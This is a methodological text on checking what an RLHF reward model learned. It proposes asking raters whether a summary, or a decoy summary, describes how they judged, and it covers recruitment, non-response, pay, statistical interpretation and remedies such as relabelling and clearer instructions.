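| 4. Pay by the hour, whatever the rater answers | Yes, in annotation projects |
| 5. Have outside researchers collect the answers | Yes, in interview studies |
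| 6. Repeat some old comparisons, with the two answers swapped round | Yes, in annotation projects |
| 7. Show some raters the real summary and others a decoy | Only in psychology experiments |
| 8. Ask whether each statement fits, goes too far or leaves something out | Yes, in interview studies |
| 9. Ask separately whether answers ought to be scored that way | Proposal |
| 10. Show raters their own record and reveal the decoy | Partly, in interview studies and experiments |

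### Whom to invite, and when

In Vietnam, Rakowski and colleagues couldn't choose their participants themselves. A contact at the national park made the final selection of staff, and village heads recruited the villagers. A labelling company given the same role could easily pick its most agreeable raters. It would be safer for the developer to draw names at random from everyone whose choices are in the training data, including people who have left, and have the platform forward the invitations. If the records show that raters were divided, the developer could invite extra people from the smaller group so that the group's acceptance rate doesn't depend on a few replies.

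Many people won't reply. For *How young people perceive change to occur in family therapy*, a study of treatment for anorexia, researchers tried to contact 15 participants up to three times each. Three replied, and all three said the results fitted their experience. For *Community perceptions of vaccination among influential stakeholders*, researchers phoned people in rural India several months after running focus groups with them. Overall, those who took part agreed with the findings. This made the researchers more confident, but people who disliked the findings may have been less willing to discuss them.

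A developer should therefore treat a missing reply as missing data, not as agreement. Suppose it sends the summary to 150 raters, 100 reply and 80 accept it. The true acceptance rate is 53% (80 of 150) if the other 50 would all have rejected the summary, and 87% (130 of 150) if they would all have accepted it.

The developer can often narrow this range because, unlike an interviewer, it has a record of how the raters who didn't reply judged. In the brevity example, 60 of 100 raters preferred brief answers and 40 preferred detailed ones. Suppose 45 of the 60 reply and 36 of them accept the summary, while only 15 of the 40 reply and 6 accept. Overall, 42 of the 60 who replied accepted, or 70%. But the acceptance rate was 80% among those who preferred brief answers and 40% among those who preferred detailed ones, and weighting those rates by the full size of each group gives 64%. *From Noise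 to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends collecting background information about annotators partly because it allows corrections like this. The correction still assumes that, within each group, people who reply are like people who don't.

Joan will forget her comparisons after a few months, but running the check in the middle of the project could change the ones she still has to make. If raters work in weekly batches for six weeks, the developer could train a preliminary model on the first five batches, write the summary while they finish the sixth, and run the check the following week. The developer would then have to confirm that the summary also describes the final model.

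### Pay and independence

*From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares data annotation with qualitative research and suggests that paying for time instead of for each task can encourage quality over quantity. A flat fee gives people a reason to hurry. Wojtowicz and colleagues paid each participant a flat $3.75. That was roughly $16 an hour for the moral dilemmas, where the median session took 14 minutes, and $23 an hour for the films, where it took 10. At $16 an hour, a half-hour session with all 400 raters on Joan's project would cost $3,200, plus platform fees and staff time.

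Raters also need to feel free to object. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish company about its introduction of AI tools. The company's AI programme director helped recruit them and was the only person there who knew who they were. She was also one of the 21, and one of the 12 who later commented on the findings. The findings included complaints about pressure to adopt AI, so some of the other participants may have been careful about what they said. One participant said colleagues had discussed some of these matters "in the corridors and during lunches" but had never openly confronted them.

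Rakowski and colleagues kept more distance from the authorities by running the village sessions without law enforcement or conservation groups and meeting in local homes instead of ranger stations. For raters, the equivalent would be an outside team that collects the replies and never tells the developer or the labelling company who said what. The team would need raters' past choices to interpret the replies, but the platform could supply those choices under code numbers instead of names. The invitation should also promise that nothing a rater says will affect her approval score or her chances of future work.

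### Before the rater sees the summary

The session should start with the tasks that reading a summary could influence. Joan first guesses which answers she picked in some of her old comparisons, then judges about ten old pairs again. Swapping the order of the answers when she judges them again would show whether she tends to pick whichever comes first.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a similar check. Annotators rated how alike two AI answers were in form, in meaning and overall, and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order. For each kind of similarity, they gave exactly the same rating on 16 to 19 of 24 repeats. They also rated pairs of identical answers, which were included to catch careless annotators, and gave these the highest possible score in 46 of 48 ratings. This second test would work for Joan only if the form let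 her say that two answers were equally good. Otherwise, she would have to pick one of two identical answers however carefully she read them.

The developer should set the rules for discarding careless replies before reading any. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Rules like these are reasonable, but a developer who wrote them after reading the replies might start to treat disagreement as abnormal.

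### The summary and the questions

The software then picks at random whether Joan sees the real summary or a decoy. The developer should already have run the prediction test on both.

Alami and colleagues sent participants a 15-page report, then went through every finding with them in individual interviews. Raters filling in an online form won't have an interviewer to keep them engaged, so the summary has to be much shorter. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people profiles with ten entries, covering their five most positive and five most negative tastes. Ten short statements is probably about the most a rater will read carefully.

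For each finding, Alami and colleagues asked participants whether it reflected their experience, whether any interpretation seemed inaccurate or overstated, and whether relevant experiences were missing. Participants generally agreed with the findings, and their comments added detail but led to no changes. The question about overstatement is still worth copying, because someone who is reluctant to call a statement false may be willing to say it goes too far.

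For the statement "raters on this project favoured longer answers", the form could ask Joan:

1. Did you usually judge this way when you made your comparisons? (Yes, no, or can't remember)
2. Do you think most raters on the project did? (Yes, no, or can't tell)
3. Is the statement too strong, or wrong for some kinds of request?
4. Does it leave out anything that mattered to you?
5. Should a chatbot's answers get higher scores for being longer?

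The first four questions are about recognition and the fifth is about endorsement. Nobody has tested whether the order affects the answers, so the developer could start with the fifth question for half of the raters and compare the two groups' answers.

*Global Health as “umbrella term”*, a study of medical teaching in Germany, used an online form to ask its interviewees to rate their agreement with each finding and add comments, and seven of the 11 did so. Rating scales can confuse people, though. Park staff in Vietnam struggled with a four-point scale of importance, so Rakowski and colleagues switched to simple rankings. A trial run with about ten raters should reveal such problems.

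The developer should show Joan example pairs only after she has answered the questions, since well-chosen examples could make even a decoy look proven. The developer could then show her how often she picked the longer answer, next to the figure for all raters. *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors* reports that researchers in the Dutch study of older people and technology did something similar, telling participants how they seemed to differ from the others. If Joan revises her answers after seeing her record, the developer should keep both versions. Before the session ends, the developer should tell anyone who saw a decoy that it was false.

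### What 80 acceptances are worth

Suppose 200 raters reply, and the developer counts a rater as accepting a summary if she recognises it as a description of how she judged. Of the 100 who saw the true summary, 80 accept it, and of the 100 who saw a decoy, 65 accept it.

The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.2 points, the square root of (0.80 × 0.20 / 100) + (0.65 × 0.35 / 100). The standard error measures how much the difference would vary from one random sample of raters to another. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 3 to 27 points, so the raters can probably tell the true summary from the decoy, but the difference could be very small. With 200 raters in each group and the same acceptance rates, the interval would be about 6 to 24 points.

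When raters accept 80% of true summaries and 65% of false ones, one rater's answer is weak evidence of whether a summary is true. If the summary had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, one acceptance raises that chance to 80 / (80 + 65), or about 55%. One rejection lowers it to 20 / (20 + 35), or about 36%. A rejection is more informative because raters accept most summaries, true or false. If the real difference between the acceptance rates were only 3 points, an acceptance would raise the chance to 51%.

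The two rates also limit how many raters can have told the summaries apart. Ignoring sampling error, at least 15% of raters would accept the true summary and reject the decoy, because the rates differ by 15 points. At most 35% would, because the other 65% accept the decoy. At least 45% would accept both. If the developer announced that "80% of our raters recognised the model" without mentioning the decoy, most readers would think the result was much better than it is.

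The decoy comparison doesn't work the same way for endorsement. If a decoy leads Joan to say that short answers ought to score higher, she hasn't made a mistake, because she may sincerely think so. To find out whether raters endorse the trade-offs the model makes, the developer could show them a pair in which the longer answer is less accurate and ask which should score higher.

### Reading acceptance alongside accuracy

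To interpret the replies, the developer also needs to know whether the model's predictive accuracy is high or low for these raters, because their inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose the model predicts 72% of new choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* estimates a limit of about 80% for its raters, which would make 72% fairly high. If raters repeat 85% of their choices, the limit rises to about 92%, and 72% looks low.

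The table gives the most likely explanation for each combination and what to do next. Raters "endorse" a summary if they recognise it and approve of it, and "disown" it if they recognise it but disapprove.

| Raters' response | High predictive accuracy | Low predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | The model probably learned something raters stand by, if the decoy did clearly worse. Keep the model and publish both acceptance rates. | The summary may be too vague to reject, or describe an ideal that raters don't follow closely. Compare it with the decoy and test it on harder pairs. |
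| Recognise but disown | The model learned a real habit that raters don't defend. Ask whether it came from haste or from the instructions, then change the instructions or the labels. | The model learned one bad habit and missed much of what raters cared about. Correct the instructions before paying for more labels. |
| Reject | The summary may be wrong, the model may reward something that merely accompanies what raters wanted, or raters may lack self-insight. Test pairs that separate these explanations. | The model may have had too little data, or may have averaged raters who disagree. Compare individual raters' choices, then refit or split the model. |

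A rater might also say that nobody judged this way but that they should have. Her answer belongs in the bottom row, because she likes the rule but rejects it as a description of how raters judged.

Raters in a real group will usually fall into several rows. If 50 raters endorse the summary, 30 disown it and 20 reject it, the developer should look at how each set of raters judged before settling on one explanation. When accuracy is low but individual raters are very consistent, the most likely problem is disagreement among them, as in the brevity example.

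### Choosing a remedy

Rewriting the summary takes the least work, and it is the right option if the model is fine but the wording isn't. For example, raters who reject "length" might accept "thoroughness". But the new wording has to pass the faithfulness test too, or the developer could keep softening the summary until nobody could object to it.

If the fault is in the existing labels, the developer can correct some of them and retrain the model. Movva and colleagues did this with votes from LMArena, where visitors tended to vote against answers that refused harmful requests. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this preference most strongly and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. This took some computing time but no new human work, and it deliberately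 made the model less faithful to visitors' votes. A developer could defend reversing labels if the raters had disowned the preference, or if their role was only to extend the designers' judgment. It would be much harder to defend if the raters had authority and stood by their choices.

The developer could also use raters' corrections when fitting the model, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did with their participants' feedback. The feedback helped most when the model was fitted to only a few of a person's choices, and the benefit faded as more were added. Corrections might therefore improve a model of Joan alone but do little for one trained on many thousands of comparisons.

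New labels cost much more than the half-hour check with 400 raters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that 19,500 expert judgments would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. At about $4.20 each, 2,000 new comparisons would cost roughly $8,400.

The new comparisons also have to offer the choice that was missing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that sampling more answers in the usual way often doesn't provide it. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that reflected traditional values, so raters who preferred such answers usually couldn't choose one. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Similarly, collecting more pairs in which the long answers also have warnings would cost money without showing whether Joan cares about length or warnings.

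If raters followed the rating instructions but reject what the reward model learned, it makes sense to change the instructions. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the designers of InstructGPT wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Raters on a project like that might be objecting more to the designers' rules than to their own judgments.

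Clearer instructions can greatly increase agreement between annotators. Wan and colleagues describe a project in which annotators marked tweets as ironic or not. Their agreement was only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. After a discussion, the researchers refined the definition of irony and added an "ambiguous" label, and two experts who relabelled the tweets reached 0.92. Some of the improvement may have come from using experts. Higher agreement also isn't always better, since strict instructions can hide real differences of opinion. And the old labels won't reflect the new instructions, so the developer will probably have to pay for new ones.

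If raters want different things, the developer can split the model or adjust the weight of one feature for each person. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of the annotators in one dataset, unlike the majority, preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. They gave each annotator a personal weight for this feature, based on up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of the annotators' other choices by at most 1.1%. The average gain was small, but it may have been larger for people in the minority. However, the developer has to keep records of individual raters and find out which version each user wants.

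Finally, the developer can keep the model and record the dissent. The vaccination study in India did this on a small scale, stating in its report where participants had disagreed with the findings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* goes further and recommends releasing each annotator's choices separately instead of only the combined result. It notes that after 2022 the developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they had trained them. Publishing more would take little effort, but it can't satisfy raters who had authority to decide.

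It usually makes sense to rule out a bad summary first, then look for faults in the existing data, and only then pay for new labels. But if a rule could cause harm, such as rewarding confident medical answers regardless of accuracy, the developer should stop using the model for those questions while investigating.

### Checking again after a change

A change that fixes one problem can cause another. If the developer adds many short answers to stop the model rewarding length, and those answers contain warnings, the model may start to reward warnings on harmless requests. The developer therefore has to measure accuracy again, write a new summary and test its faithfulness before going back to raters.

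A changed model or summary also needs a new decoy comparison, because the old acceptance rate was measured on the previous version. Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of making a worthless summary look clearly better than its decoy, a developer who tries five different worthless summaries has about a 23% chance of at least one apparent success. The developer should therefore report every attempt, including the ones that failed.

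The raters from the first check aren't ideal for the second. They have already read a summary, in some cases a false one, which may have changed how they judge. Those who suggested the change may also like the new version because it includes their own corrections, as may have happened in the film experiment. With 400 raters, the developer could invite 200 to the first check and save the rest for the second.

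The second group could also compare the old and new models. Wojtowicz and colleagues had participants rate each model's prediction on a separate pair of options, where possible one on which the two models disagreed. A developer could show raters 20 such pairs and ask which model's verdict is better, without saying which model is new. If they prefer the old model's verdicts, the new model is probably worse, even if its summary is more popular.

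If no unused raters are left, the developer can recruit new people to say whether they endorse the change, though new people can't tell whether the model now describes how the original raters judged.
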